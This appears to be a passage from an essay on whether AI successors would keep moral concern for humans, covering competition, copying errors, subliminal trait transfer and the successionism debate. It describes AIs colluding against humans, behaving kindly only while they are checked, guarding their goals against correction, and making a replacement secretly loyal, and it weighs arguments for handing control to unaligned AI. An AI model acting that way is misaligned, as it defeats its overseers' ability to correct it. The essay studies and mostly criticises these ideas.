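Hendrycks thinks machines that can trade favours may well cooperate with one another, and they have much more in common with each other than with us. But humans would soon have little to offer in return, so machines may have little reason to cooperate with us, just as people rarely cooperate with ravens. He points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and would not like AIs to treat us as we treat cows. So competition could produce machines that care for each other but have no moral concern for people.

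### How quickly caring machines would lose ground

In the example of 99 caring machines and one uncaring one, leave out the copying errors and let the uncaring kind go on growing 2% faster at every step. If *s* is the share of caring machines at the start and *g* is the growth advantage of the others, the two kinds are equal in number after

*n* = ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) / ln(1 + *g*)

steps, which here is ln(99) / ln(1.02), or about 232. After another 232 steps, the caring machines are down to 1%.

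| Uncaring machines at the start | Their growth advantage per step | Steps until the two kinds are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 48 |
| 1% | 2% | 232 |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 4,600 |
| One in a million | 2% | 698 |
| 1% | One billionth | about 4.6 billion |

Making uncaring machines ten thousand times rarer at the start only triples the time they take to displace caring ones, while making their advantage twenty times smaller lengthens it about twentyfold. So it matters more that caring puts a system at little disadvantage than that developers catch nearly every uncaring system.

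How soon the caring majority would be gone also depends on the length of a step. The 232 steps would take 232 years if each lasted a year, but about ten days if each lasted an hour. Hendrycks expects generations of AI to take minutes eventually.

By this arithmetic, competition would remove concern for humans much more slowly than concern for hens. Greenblatt and Christiano thought that keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. If it slowed the AI's growth by a similar fraction, competition would take billions of steps to remove that concern. Giving battery hens a decent life raises the price of every egg, so a farm manager that insisted on it would quickly lose customers to one that didn't. But concern for humans takes so few resources only if it means just keeping them alive. A machine that won't lie to people, or won't move a village to reach the ore beneath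 it, gives up opportunities that its rivals take, and nobody knows how much these are worth.

If there is plenty of unclaimed energy, the caring machines can also keep growing in number while their share falls, and the people they protect may hardly notice. The trouble begins when the unclaimed energy runs out and the majority wants the energy the minority holds.

### Competing first and caring later

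A caring machine doesn't have to act on its concern straight away. Suppose one machine wants hens to live well in the distant future, and its rival wants only to expand. Both have the same reason to gather resources now, so the caring machine can reinvest everything and grow as fast as its rival. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the related point that if AI systems are equally good at getting what they need whatever their final goals are, the tendency of some values to outcompete others mostly disappears.

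A patient machine can do whatever fitness requires without valuing fitness for its own sake. This is a good reply to the claim that every value must give way to fitness. It also counts against Hendrycks's suggestion that AIs able to edit themselves might come to value fitness directly, and that those that did not would lose out.

A patient machine might preserve its concern for others by waiting to act on it, but this would not help those who need it now. Hens in cages today gain nothing from a machine that will open the cages in a thousand years, and hungry people cannot wait that long for food. The machine would also have to match its rivals' lies and land grabs for as long as the competition lasted, because it would lose ground whenever it slowed down to act decently.

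Putting off concern until the competition is over also works only if the competition ends. A machine that always puts off caring behaves exactly like one that doesn't care. Selection then won't remove its concern, but nothing will maintain it either. Copying errors could remove the concern, and no one would see a difference until the machine was supposed to act on it.

### Agreements among successors and lasting control

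Successors might instead agree to limit the competition. In the worked example, taxing the uncaring machines' holdings at about 2% per step would cancel their advantage. Bostrom thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could save what people value, by changing which kinds of beings do well.

Hendrycks proposes a similar institution, an "AI Leviathan", in which AIs band together, with human help, against any system that tries to dominate the rest. He borrows the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans joined forces against would-be tyrants, and that a group armed with spears could stop even a strong man from ruling it.

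The arrangement works only while no single machine is stronger than all the others combined. Its members might also collude against humans, who would have little to offer them. Hendrycks hopes the relationship between humans and machines will resemble that of corals and the algae inside them, which benefit each other on unequal terms. He admits that selection would push against this, since machines could operate more efficiently without us.

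It would also be hard to tell who should pay the tax. Boehm noticed that predatory people usually behave well when others would punish them, and so pass on their tendencies anyway. An uncaring machine could likewise treat people kindly whenever it was being checked. The tax might still be worth having, since people gain from kind treatment whatever the motive, but it would not preserve moral concern.

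Competition could also end because one group wins it. Forethought argues that AI able to do every task as well and as cheaply as a person would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Such an institution would first need uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then rely on loyal machines for all essential work, so strikes and mutinies would not threaten it. It could also watch everybody else closely enough to stop them from arming. Old age would not remove its leaders. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it, but a world government would have no other countries to fight.

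Selection between rivals would then stop. But the argument applies equally to kind and cruel institutions. Forethought's examples of goals an institution could preserve include democratic decision-making, reverence for a particular religion, and doing whatever some group of people would have wanted. If the group were the landlord and his friends, the lowest caste would have no prospect of a better landlord. If it were ten people like Anna, hens might get their 1% permanently.

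Forethought claims only that such institutions are feasible. It adds that some stability may be needed to keep bad values out permanently, and it favours institutions that change only through processes people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. That seems the best version of the idea, though it depends on who counts as a voter.

### Copying errors from one generation to the next

Even without rivals, a line of successors could lose its moral concern over many generations. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing it on, and a line that loses it never recovers it, the chance that it survives falls below half after 69 generations and is about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100.

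The assumption that errors only accumulate matters a lot. If a line that had lost its concern also had a 1% chance per generation of regaining it, about 57% of lines would have it after 100 generations, and the figure would never fall below half. But a random change is more likely to break a complicated thing than to mend it. A machine that had become indifferent to people would probably need several chance changes at once to care about them again.

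Losses from competition and copying errors also speed each other up. In the example with 99 caring machines, competition alone takes 232 steps to make the caring and uncaring machines equal in number. With a 1% copying error added, it takes about 45.

Human parents pass on their values with much less than 99% reliability. In *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (1968), Jennings and Niemi compared the 1965 answers of American high-school seniors and their parents. On a scale where 1 means the two generations rank in the same order and 0 means no relation, party loyalty scored 0.47, support for federal action to integrate schools 0.34, willingness to let an elected communist take office 0.13, and willingness to let someone give a speech against religion 0.05. The last two questions were about tolerance of people one dislikes, which is closer to the width of a moral circle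 than party loyalty is.

These figures are correlations, so they can't be compared directly with a 99% chance of keeping a value. If each generation learned only from its parents, with a correlation of 0.47 each time, the correlation between a person and their tenth-generation descendant would be below 0.001. Human societies keep their values far better than that. Children also learn from teachers, neighbours, friends and books, and one father's odd opinions are outweighed by everybody else's.

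Many successors might lack this protection. A model trained mostly on the output of its predecessor is like a child who learns mostly from one parent. Human writing could play the role of the child's neighbours, provided that developers kept using it and later models still had a reason to read it.

### How a machine could keep its goals

Parents put up with children who disagree with them, but a machine with a strong goal might not accept a successor that doesn't share it. If it wants hens to live well, it can expect fewer of them to do so once an indifferent machine replaces it, so it has a reason to check its successor before handing over. A machine that wants paperclips has the same reason, which comes from having a goal about the future, whether or not that goal is good.

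Checking for errors helps a great deal. If a machine catches 99 of every 100, the chance of losing moral concern in a given generation drops from 1% to 0.01%, and about 99% of lines still have that concern after 100 generations.

How much concern can be lost unnoticed depends on which earlier machine each successor is compared with. Suppose a machine compares each successor with the one just before it and cannot detect a change smaller than 1%. Undetected losses of 0.9% per generation would then leave only about 40% of the original concern after 100 generations. If it compares each successor with the first machine instead, it will detect any total loss above 1%.

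Forethought builds its proposals around this idea. An institution could store the original minds and start a fresh copy for each hard decision. The copy would have had no chance to drift, and would need to learn only what the case required. For routine work, the institution could often reset its machines to a state it had already tested. It could also have several machines judge the same question and follow the majority. If three machines each go wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority goes wrong about 0.03% of the time.

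Machines trained on the same text are not fully independent. Three of them will probably make the same mistake about sofas or crickets, and would then vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Forethought would give the copies the same facts in different orders and see whether they still agreed. This would catch some of these errors, but not a flaw that the original already had.

Storing a value is easier than applying it to a new situation. Digital copies can correct their own errors, and an institution could keep many of them on different continents. Forethought observes that we have the Bible but cannot ask the people who wrote it about technologies they never imagined, and a stored mind could at least answer. But it would first have to learn about the new situation, and what it learned might change it.

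Forethought accepts that this part of its case is less certain. People seem to store their values as a messy mix of habits and intuitions, and if AI does too, learning could unintentionally shift its values. On balance, Forethought still thinks an institution could probably remove any internal source of drift it wanted to, as a last resort by banning the research that causes it, including philosophy.

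Resetting machines whenever their values change would stop good changes as well as bad ones. If Anna thought harder about poultry sheds and gave animals 10 units instead of 1, a system built to preserve the original Anna might treat this as a fault and reset her. Hendrycks similarly argues that if advanced AI had arrived in the 1960s, its objectives would have reflected the racism and sexism of the time. Machines that are good at preserving concern would also preserve its limits. And if the machines are conscious, running them under test conditions and resetting them whenever they change would repeat much of what OpenMind did to Emma.

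Self-referring preferences are different, because a machine that wants 80 units for itself gains nothing by building another that wants 80 units for its own use. It would do better to build one that serves it. Forethought notes a related problem with brain emulations, whose copies could come into conflict because each pursues its own happiness. So a selfish machine has a motive to correct errors in everything except its selfishness, which it would rather not pass on.

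Developers do not want today's models to protect their own goals from being changed. Tice and colleagues counted it as misbehaviour when a model made its replacement secretly loyal to the original. They were right, because a model that can stop its developers from removing its kindness can also stop them from correcting its mistakes.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data can fail to show a developer what one model passes to the next, as Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning*. They told a model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain list of numbers and trained a second model on the rest.

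After training on numbers from a model that loved owls, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a follow-up, describes a model that was trained the same way on numbers from a cat-loving model and answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

Worse traits passed on too. Cloud and colleagues used a model that had turned hostile after training on insecure code, as in the experiment by Betley and colleagues. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output and trained another model on what was left. That model gave hostile or dangerous answers to nearly 10% of open questions, while the same model without this training gave none.

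The effect appeared reliably only when the two models had the same starting point, meaning that developers had made both by further training the same base model. Numbers from a model of one family had little effect on a model from another. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a proof about a simplified case. Making a model love owls shifts its internal settings in some direction from the starting point. If a second model with the same starting point is trained to imitate any of the first one's output, its settings have to move in roughly the same direction, so it picks up the love of owls too. If the second model has a different starting point, imitating the same output moves its settings in an unrelated direction.

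It is unclear how general the effect is. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found it in a small Google model, but rewording the prompts usually suppressed it. The follow-up on LoRA attributes the effect to LoRA itself, a form of further training that needs less computation because it adjusts a small set of added settings and leaves the rest of the model alone. OpenAI does not publish how it trains models for its customers, so outsiders cannot easily check whether LoRA explains the results on its models. However, Cloud and colleagues also found a version of the effect without LoRA, in a tiny network that recognises handwritten digits.

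A caring model might pass on its concern to its successors in data that has nothing to do with concern, which would help the trait last. A model whose character had flipped would pass that on as well, and filtering the data would not catch it. This kind of transfer needs a shared starting point, which suggests that the risk is greatest between versions of one model. If a company trained its next model from scratch, the transfer would probably stop, and any concern the old model had would have to reach the new one by some other route.

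### How far AI systems build their successors today

The laboratories' own figures for 2026 suggest that AI does a large and growing part of the work, with people still directing it. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. But this figure measures only code, and people can decide what to build without writing any of it.

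In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the measurement relies partly on the systems it measures.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that humans had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

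There are few outside tests, and their results are less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both sets of results.

So today's models are not yet choosing their successors. The published figures include both models that speed up a data pipeline and models that write or grade the examples from which the next model learns how to treat people. Only the second kind of work has much influence on whether the successor will care about anyone, and neither company has published how often models do it.

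## Whether successors with different values could still be good successors

After enough copying errors and rounds of competition, the machines in charge might value little of what people valued. Some people think this could still turn out well. The AI researcher Andrew Critch gave the name "successionism" to the view that AI replacing humans would be acceptable or even good. Most of its defenders say the successors must have certain qualities.

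The best-known quarrel on the subject took place at Elon Musk's 44th birthday celebration in 2015. Scott Alexander recounts in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was pro-human.

Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* summarises an article about people in the industry who share Page's attitude. They believe that consciousness can run on silicon and that digital consciousness will be worth as much as ours. Stewart (2024), in *The human biological advantage over AI*, argues instead that humans keep a biological advantage. But even if both kinds of consciousness are equally valuable, it doesn't follow that one may replace the other, just as believing that two patients matter equally doesn't justify a doctor in letting one die to free up a bed.

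It also matters whether someone is defending only a handover of power or also human extinction. Humans could lose the power to decide what happens and go on living, and their lives would then depend on how much the successors cared about them. If humans died out, the successors' concern for them would matter only until the last human died.

### Successors as descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette), Robin Hanson argues that AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them shape how they and their descendants behave, and like Moravec, he argues that these are now mostly culture, not DNA. People are now teaching AIs to value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, and AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass these values on. Since natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very strange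 ones, he thinks an instinct to fight AIs is an evolutionary mistake.

Hanson compares the fear of AI to a fear of people who live in space. Someone could argue that space is so much bigger than Earth that the people living there will eventually dominate and perhaps kill everyone on Earth, so nobody should ever leave. Hanson thinks this is a mistake because there are no space people yet, and anybody's grandchildren could be among them.

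The weak point is the appeal to natural selection, which also favours male lions that kill other males' cubs and so is a poor guide to what anyone should do. The comparison with space is also flawed, because Anna's granddaughter would still be her granddaughter if she moved to Mars, while Anna's contribution to a language model may be a few forum posts and a product review. Hanson allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to do badly in space, and many people could expect their descendants to do badly in a world run by machines.

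Defenders of machine heirs often argue that we already accept value change in our children. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson pointed out that our ancestors would be as horrified by our era as some readers are by his world of emulations. If a landlord's daughter grows up to dig a well for the lowest caste, he will see her new values as a loss, but most of us will be glad of them. A son who grows up to poison the well also has different values from his father. Children show that a change of values can be good, but we have to look at the new values to judge whether a particular change is good.

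In his review of Hanson's book, Alexander wrote that people who say they approve in advance of whatever values the future brings usually imagine values slightly more progressive than their own. He credited Hanson with describing a future that would upset even these people.

Under Hanson's argument, good successors need very little concern for humans. They need to have inherited enough of our culture to count as descendants, and a machine could inherit a love of music and markets without any interest in the people who came up with them.

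Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in September 2025 that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave four premises: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity or can enforce one view of how to run the world; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He said people can choose whether to regard the successors as their offspring and take pride in them or as strangers and be horrified, and he recommended pride.

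Sutton's premises are predictions, so they can't show that the outcome will be good. Death is inevitable too, and people still try to avoid dying early. If succession really is inevitable, the character of the successors matters more, because there will be no second chance to pick them. The article that Slashdot summarises calls the wider attitude a version of "might makes right". Sutton's fourth premise amounts to that maxim only with the added claim that the winners deserve to win. His case for pride has a similar gap, since parents' pride in their children usually depends partly on how the children behave.

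### Conditions for a worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about AI and the future, thinks only some successors would deserve to take over. The Trajectory episode *Joscha Bach* is part of his series on "worthy successors", posthuman intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". He thinks such a mind must be conscious and must also have what he calls "potentia", the capacity to keep developing new abilities and forms of life without limit. He regards permanent human rule as a fantasy.

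Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea. One speaker, former congressman Brad Carson, objected that he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish.

Faggella's conditions rule out an unconscious machine that makes paperclips forever, while Sutton's premises do not. But neither of Faggella's conditions mentions humans. A conscious mind that kept growing in ability could meet both and still treat people as builders treat the ants on a construction site.

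Critics of successionism also distrust any single measure of what makes a future good. If the measure is complexity, the best possible universe is random noise, on one standard mathematical definition, and if it is entropy, the best universe is a thin cloud of gas. Nobody has defined "potentia" precisely enough to produce a result like these, but that also means nobody could check whether a machine had it.

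In Alexander's optimistic story, AIs resemble humans but are cleverer. They live alongside humans for a while and then settle the galaxy. There they squabble over politics, build monuments to great robots, and make art that we would understand about as well as a caveman would understand *Ulysses*. In his pessimistic story, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone, erases human history because the records contain usable atoms, and spreads as a cloud of tiny robots that experience nothing. He expects something in between, which he says he could call "basically fine" or a catastrophe depending on the details.

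He cares whether the successors are conscious, whether they are separate individuals, and whether they have art, philosophy and curiosity. Physics would probably survive in any successor, since even a paperclip maximiser needs it. Music might not, because it may be an accidental by-product of how human brains work.

Some people hope to avoid the question by merging with AI. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. He notes that surgeons could already implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants one. He also notes that for about ten years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the human adds nothing.

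### Christiano's test for a good successor

In a 2018 essay, Paul Christiano asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If a future with aligned AI is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a future controlled by a good successor must be worth more than 90.

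This is a high standard, but Christiano said he was thinking mainly about what the successor would do with the other stars and galaxies, not about what would happen to people on Earth. A successor could therefore meet this standard while treating the people who built it badly.

Paul Christiano wrote that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. He thought this feeling came from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. We can imagine our automated children spreading through the universe and making strange art, but we can as easily imagine an automated PepsiCo doing the same in pursuit of profit, or of some leftover version of profit that no longer buys anything. He didn't claim that either comparison was close. But companies build AIs to do useful work that customers pay for, which makes the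 corporation at least as natural a comparison as the child.

Christiano also distinguished between having good experiences and wanting good things. If an AI can suffer, people ought to treat it well, but that doesn't mean they should be happy with whatever it decides to do. Similarly, hens deserve better than battery cages, but it doesn't follow that they should govern. He worried that companies would soon be able to make machines that are very good at winning sympathy. A PepsiCo-like AI might seem more human than humans do, and anyone who objected to putting it in charge would look like a monster.

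He nonetheless thought that some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and he argued for this from the golden rule. He wants to help poor people and farmed animals who can do little for him in return, largely because he would want their help if the positions were reversed. He feels something similar about aliens. If aligning AI proves very hard, humans will be in a similar position towards unaligned AI. We have the power because we got here first, and refusing ever to hand it over might carry a serious risk of extinction, so a "good cosmic citizen" might prefer to hand it over.

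### The simulated civilisation

Christiano's example of an AI that might deserve to be handed control is a simulated civilisation. Engineers would simulate Earth and restart the simulation until evolution produced intelligent life. Once the simulated people had a civilisation slightly less mature than ours, the engineers would show them the real world and hand them control. He called the strategy implausible as a way to build AI.

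The simulated people might do better than we would. They might think a thousand times faster than we do, and an ecological disaster would not kill them. Any AI they built would not think much faster than they did, so it would be easier to align.

If every civilisation in the universe did this, they would in effect swap worlds, and none would have to accept a 10% chance of extinction. But some would cheat. Suppose 50 of 100 civilisations hand over their worlds and 50 never would, and the civilisations they simulate are split in the same way. The generous civilisations give away 50 worlds, half of them to simulated civilisations that would never have done the same. The ungenerous then hold 75 worlds and the generous 25.

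Christiano's solution is to test the simulated people first and release them only if they would have handed over their own world. Then all 50 donated worlds go to generous civilisations. The ungenerous civilisations keep their 50 worlds and risk extinction, losing five on average. If only one civilisation in ten passed the test, the engineers would have to run about ten simulations to find one that did. Christiano added that we could be in someone else's simulation and taking this test ourselves, so it might be in our interest to be generous.

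Another participant in the discussion thought the test could be as hard as alignment. Simulating a civilisation perfectly takes a bigger computer than that civilisation has, so control could pass only to smaller and smaller civilisations. The testers would therefore have to predict what the simulated people would do from partial simulations, and nobody understands alien societies well enough for that. Christiano was more hopeful, because the testers could run the simulation many times under different conditions and recruit some of the simulated people to explain the others.

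His test selects for a kind of moral concern, since the people who pass will give up a world to strangers. It would be surprising if they starved the humans who released them, but the test does not check for this. It also gives little reason to think that the AIs companies are building would be good successors, because nobody has run them through evolution or asked whether they would give a world away.

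One commenter objected that Christiano had answered his question by redefining it. The commenter argued that if an unaligned AI is valuable because its values turned out to be close to ours, then it is aligned in the sense that matters, whether or not anyone intended it. This dispute is mostly about the word "aligned", which Christiano uses to mean intent-aligned, but the objection shows that his good successor cannot have just any values.

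An unaligned AI could also be worse than extinction if, as Moret feared, it had a use for minds that suffer and built a great many of them. Its future would then be worth less than 0 on the scale from 0 to 100.

Christiano guessed that unaligned AIs might recover about a quarter of the value lost by failing to build an aligned one, though he said that more thought could move this estimate to zero or above 90%. He recommended good successors only as a plan B, because people who build an aligned AI can still decide later to hand the universe to someone else, a choice they could not reverse.

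### Three moral views on unaligned AI

Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that the value of alignment depends on which of three moral views one holds.

The first is total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest sum of wellbeing or satisfied preferences, no matter whose they are. The machine that copied Anna's preferences spends most of its money on itself, as she does. If it enjoys its faster chips as much as she enjoys her holidays, a total utilitarian has no reason to prefer her holidays to its chips. Barnett expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families, as Anna does, so he concludes that alignment may be roughly neutral on this view.

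This argument fails if unaligned AIs would feel nothing. Erler had the same worry about robot successors. Barnett thinks consciousness is probably common among sophisticated minds. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago.

The conclusion would also fail if aligned AIs were more likely than unaligned ones to fill the universe with happy minds on purpose. Barnett doubts this because few people want to do so, and when humans create conscious beings in large numbers, it is usually for food. He also thinks AIs that learn from human text might be at least as utilitarian as people, since they would pick up human moral ideas.

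The second view puts the survival of the human species above the lives of individual people. It strongly supports alignment, and also supports delaying AI to make it safer. Barnett rejects it as a prejudice in favour of one species. He points out that its supporters would delay a cure for ageing by a hundred years to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point. About 60 million people die each year, so if the cure would have saved most of them, the delay would lead to up to 6 billion deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one point would prevent 80 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive today.

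The third view gives most weight to people who are alive now or soon will be. They want to go on living, so they have an obvious reason to want AI that shares their preferences. But they also lose a lot if AI is delayed. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, the same number expected from a 0.75% chance of everyone dying. A one-year pause that cut the risk of everyone dying from 10% to 9% would then be just worth it. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the pause would be worth it for a much smaller cut in the risk.

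Barnett cites a model by the economist Chad Jones of how much extinction risk from AI people now alive should accept. If every doubling of income is worth the same to people, the wealth AI might bring can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income soon stops mattering, that wealth justifies only a small risk, unless AI also makes people live much longer. Barnett concludes that delaying AI is probably bad for people now alive if the risk is below about one in three. That figure depends on AI delivering both great wealth and much longer lives soon.

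So alignment may leave a total utilitarian cold and still matter enormously to anyone who cares about the people now alive.

### Objections to neutrality

Ryan Greenblatt objected that Barnett was counting the wrong things, because someone who deliberately uses computers to create as much wellbeing as possible will get far more of it than someone who uses them to produce goods. If people use only 1% of their resources this way but get a thousand times as much wellbeing per unit, that 1% will account for about 91% of all the wellbeing. A total utilitarian should therefore care about who is more likely to use resources this way. Greenblatt thinks humans are, because he expects thoughtful humans to end up closer to his own views than AIs would. Barnett replied that happiness counts just as much when someone gets it selfishly, which is true but doesn't answer the point about efficiency.

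In a simple model from Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, a mind with human moral ideas could have any of a million sets of values, and humanity holds a thousand of them in equal shares, including yours. If an aligned AI follows humanity, your values get a thousandth of the influence. If an unaligned AI picks its own thousand at random, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that yours are among them, so on average they get a millionth.

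Barnett answered that the same reasoning counts against future generations. They too might have different values, and hardly anyone was a utilitarian 500 years ago. Shah agreed that some future generations could be terrible, such as one that glorified war and enslaved its enemies, but he expects to have more in common with future humans than with AIs. He also thinks some humans are utilitarians partly because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and an AI might lack these.

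Shah's model treats the values of AIs as a random draw, but AIs that learn from human writing are unlikely to have values that random. The experiments with tractors and forced choices support him in another way, since models that know human values well often fail to act on them. Neutrality seems hard to defend on this evidence, because it requires AIs to be conscious and about as likely as humans to care about other minds, and nobody has shown either.

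Other commenters thought that even a total utilitarian should support alignment to keep options open, because people could hand over to AIs later if AIs proved better at filling the universe with happy minds. Barnett replied that this assumes people will make good use of the option, and that waiting is not neutral, because the people now alive will die and new ones will replace them anyway.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett makes a practical proposal that is milder than succession. He would be happy to bring unaligned AIs into the legal system and grant them some control of the future, as he would with human children. The law forbids children from killing their parents for their property. If AIs had to obey the same law, humans would have some protection whether or not the AIs cared about them, as long as someone could enforce it.

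### A preference for one's own kind

Nina Panickssery rejects successionism because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not kill or sterilise her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place, and she feels the same about humanity. She does not claim that only biological humans can have value, which she agrees would be hard to justify.

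She would accept very gradual change, in which each generation comes from the one before it and endorses the next. She contrasts chimpanzees that evolved into humans with chimpanzees that raised llamas for meat. In the second case, the llamas became clever and good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet. She would also understand building a worthy AI if human extinction were nearly certain, but she objects to choosing extinction for the sake of a better replacement.

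One reader replied that biology also gives people a wish to hurt their opponents, which decent people try to restrain. The landlord is a harder case for Panickssery, because he too prefers his own kind, and that is why the lowest caste has no well. But Anna giving 15 units to her family is different from the landlord keeping water from his neighbours. Panickssery uses her preference to refuse to be replaced, which is closer to what Anna does. The same preference would be a bad reason to mistreat conscious machines that already exist.

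Another reader turned her preference into a more general argument. Most people alive today don't want AI to replace humanity, and their wish counts because they have it, just as a person's wish not to die counts although they won't be around to regret dying. The machines that would replace us don't exist yet, so they have no wish to exist, and nobody is disappointed if they are never built. On this account, the eight billion people alive today have a stake in the decision that the successors lack.

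Critics answered that the successors, once built, would be very glad to exist. One also noted that engineers already design bridges to hold people who are not yet born. But the engineers expect those people to be born regardless of the bridge. It is much less clear that anyone owes it to a possible person to create them.

This is a good argument against building replacements, but it weakens once conscious AIs exist. If a trillion of them wanted a share of the future, their wishes would count too. The argument also permits succession if people come to want it, and people change their minds about such things over a lifetime. One reader said his younger self would have been horrified by the man he is now. The argument therefore makes succession depend on consent, and people are unlikely to consent to rulers who don't care about them.

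People's wishes also conflict in ways that dividing up territory can't settle. Some people want to preserve Earth's wild places, and others want to end the suffering of the animals in them. Neither group would be satisfied with its own galaxy if the other got its way on Earth.

### Limits on how either side may treat the other

Alexander tests the view that advanced successors are entitled to take our place by imagining that scientists detect a huge alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would want humans to fight back if they could. He does not think this would be prejudice, since it would be strange to call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people.

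Alexander relies here on basic rights to life, liberty and property. If the aliens want to kill us, he writes, "they're not as superior to us as they think". He would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that didn't want to replace us by force.

How successors treat humans is evidence of their character. Successors that killed humans before spreading across the galaxy would be unlikely to treat other beings they met gently.

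Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, applied similar limits to humans. In a 2024 essay, he asked what it would take to be nicer than Clippy, an imaginary AI that wants only paperclips. Clippy is frightening because it would kill people and take what they own to get more paperclips, though people tend to think its fault is its taste. A neighbour who loves paperclips and keeps a shed full of them does no harm. If humans seized everything from beings with odd values in order to fill the universe with joy, they would be behaving much as Clippy does, even though their goal is better.

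Being nicer than Clippy includes respecting boundaries, which means leaving harmless beings alone even if their goals seem pointless, and asking the same in return. Successors with very different values could therefore be acceptable, since they could want things that mean nothing to us and still leave us our homes. Respecting boundaries doesn't oblige people to give way to an AI that is trying to kill them.

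Respect for boundaries is less help before the AI exists. Two neighbours can agree to respect a fence, but engineers training an AI have nobody to make an agreement with yet, and they have to choose what it will want. Respecting boundaries also does nothing for someone who needs help. If successors took all the empty land and left Anna what she owned, they would not have trespassed, but her grandchildren might still have nowhere to live.

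In The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, Carlsmith's own candidate for a successor is a wiser civilisation helped by AI. If humans were still part of it, they could find out what the new minds were like before giving them more power.

### Successors kind to everyone except humans, or only to humans

Successors could care about humans without caring about other minds, or the reverse. Some might be kind to all minds except humans, closing the poultry sheds and building a trillion contented machines while giving human beings no weight at all. Others might be kind only to humans, providing everyone with a comfortable home, good medicine and plenty of cheap factory-farmed chicken, all produced by machines that are conscious and miserable.

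The views in this debate lead to different verdicts on these cases. The verdicts below follow from each view's premises, but its proponents may not have reached them.

| View | Kind to all except humans | Kind only to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Possibly very good, if there are enough happy minds | Possibly terrible, if enough minds suffer |
| The human species comes first | Unacceptable if humans die out | Acceptable |
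| The wishes of people now alive come first | Unacceptable to nearly everyone | Acceptable, except to people who care about the others |
| Faggella's two conditions | Could pass | Could pass |
| The golden rule | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Successors that were kind to all except humans would need a reason for the exception. If they believed that humans feel nothing, they would probably be wrong about hens too, since hens have similar nerves. If they were punishing humans for factory farming, they would also be punishing babies and vegetarians. If they had no reason, other minds would also have grounds for worry, because successors that arbitrarily exclude one group might later exclude another.

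Patel raised a more likely version with Sutskever, in which humans count equally but machines vastly outnumber them. Humans would then lose most disputes over land, even if nobody disliked them. Total utilitarians might accept this. Whether the successors also respected boundaries would matter a great deal to the people losing their homes.

Successors that were kind only to humans would be closer to what developers are trying to build, since an AI that adds up the wishes of people like Anna gives animals 1%. People already slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, about ten for each person alive. Successors that could produce food and labour more cheaply might multiply that number, or replace the animals with machines that suffer. Of the two futures, this one could contain more suffering.

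It would also be the easier one to correct, if the successors cared about people's wishes and not only their comfort. People could still visit a poultry shed and change their minds, and the successors would then have a reason to close it. But the hens' treatment would depend on humans becoming kinder, which has happened slowly so far.
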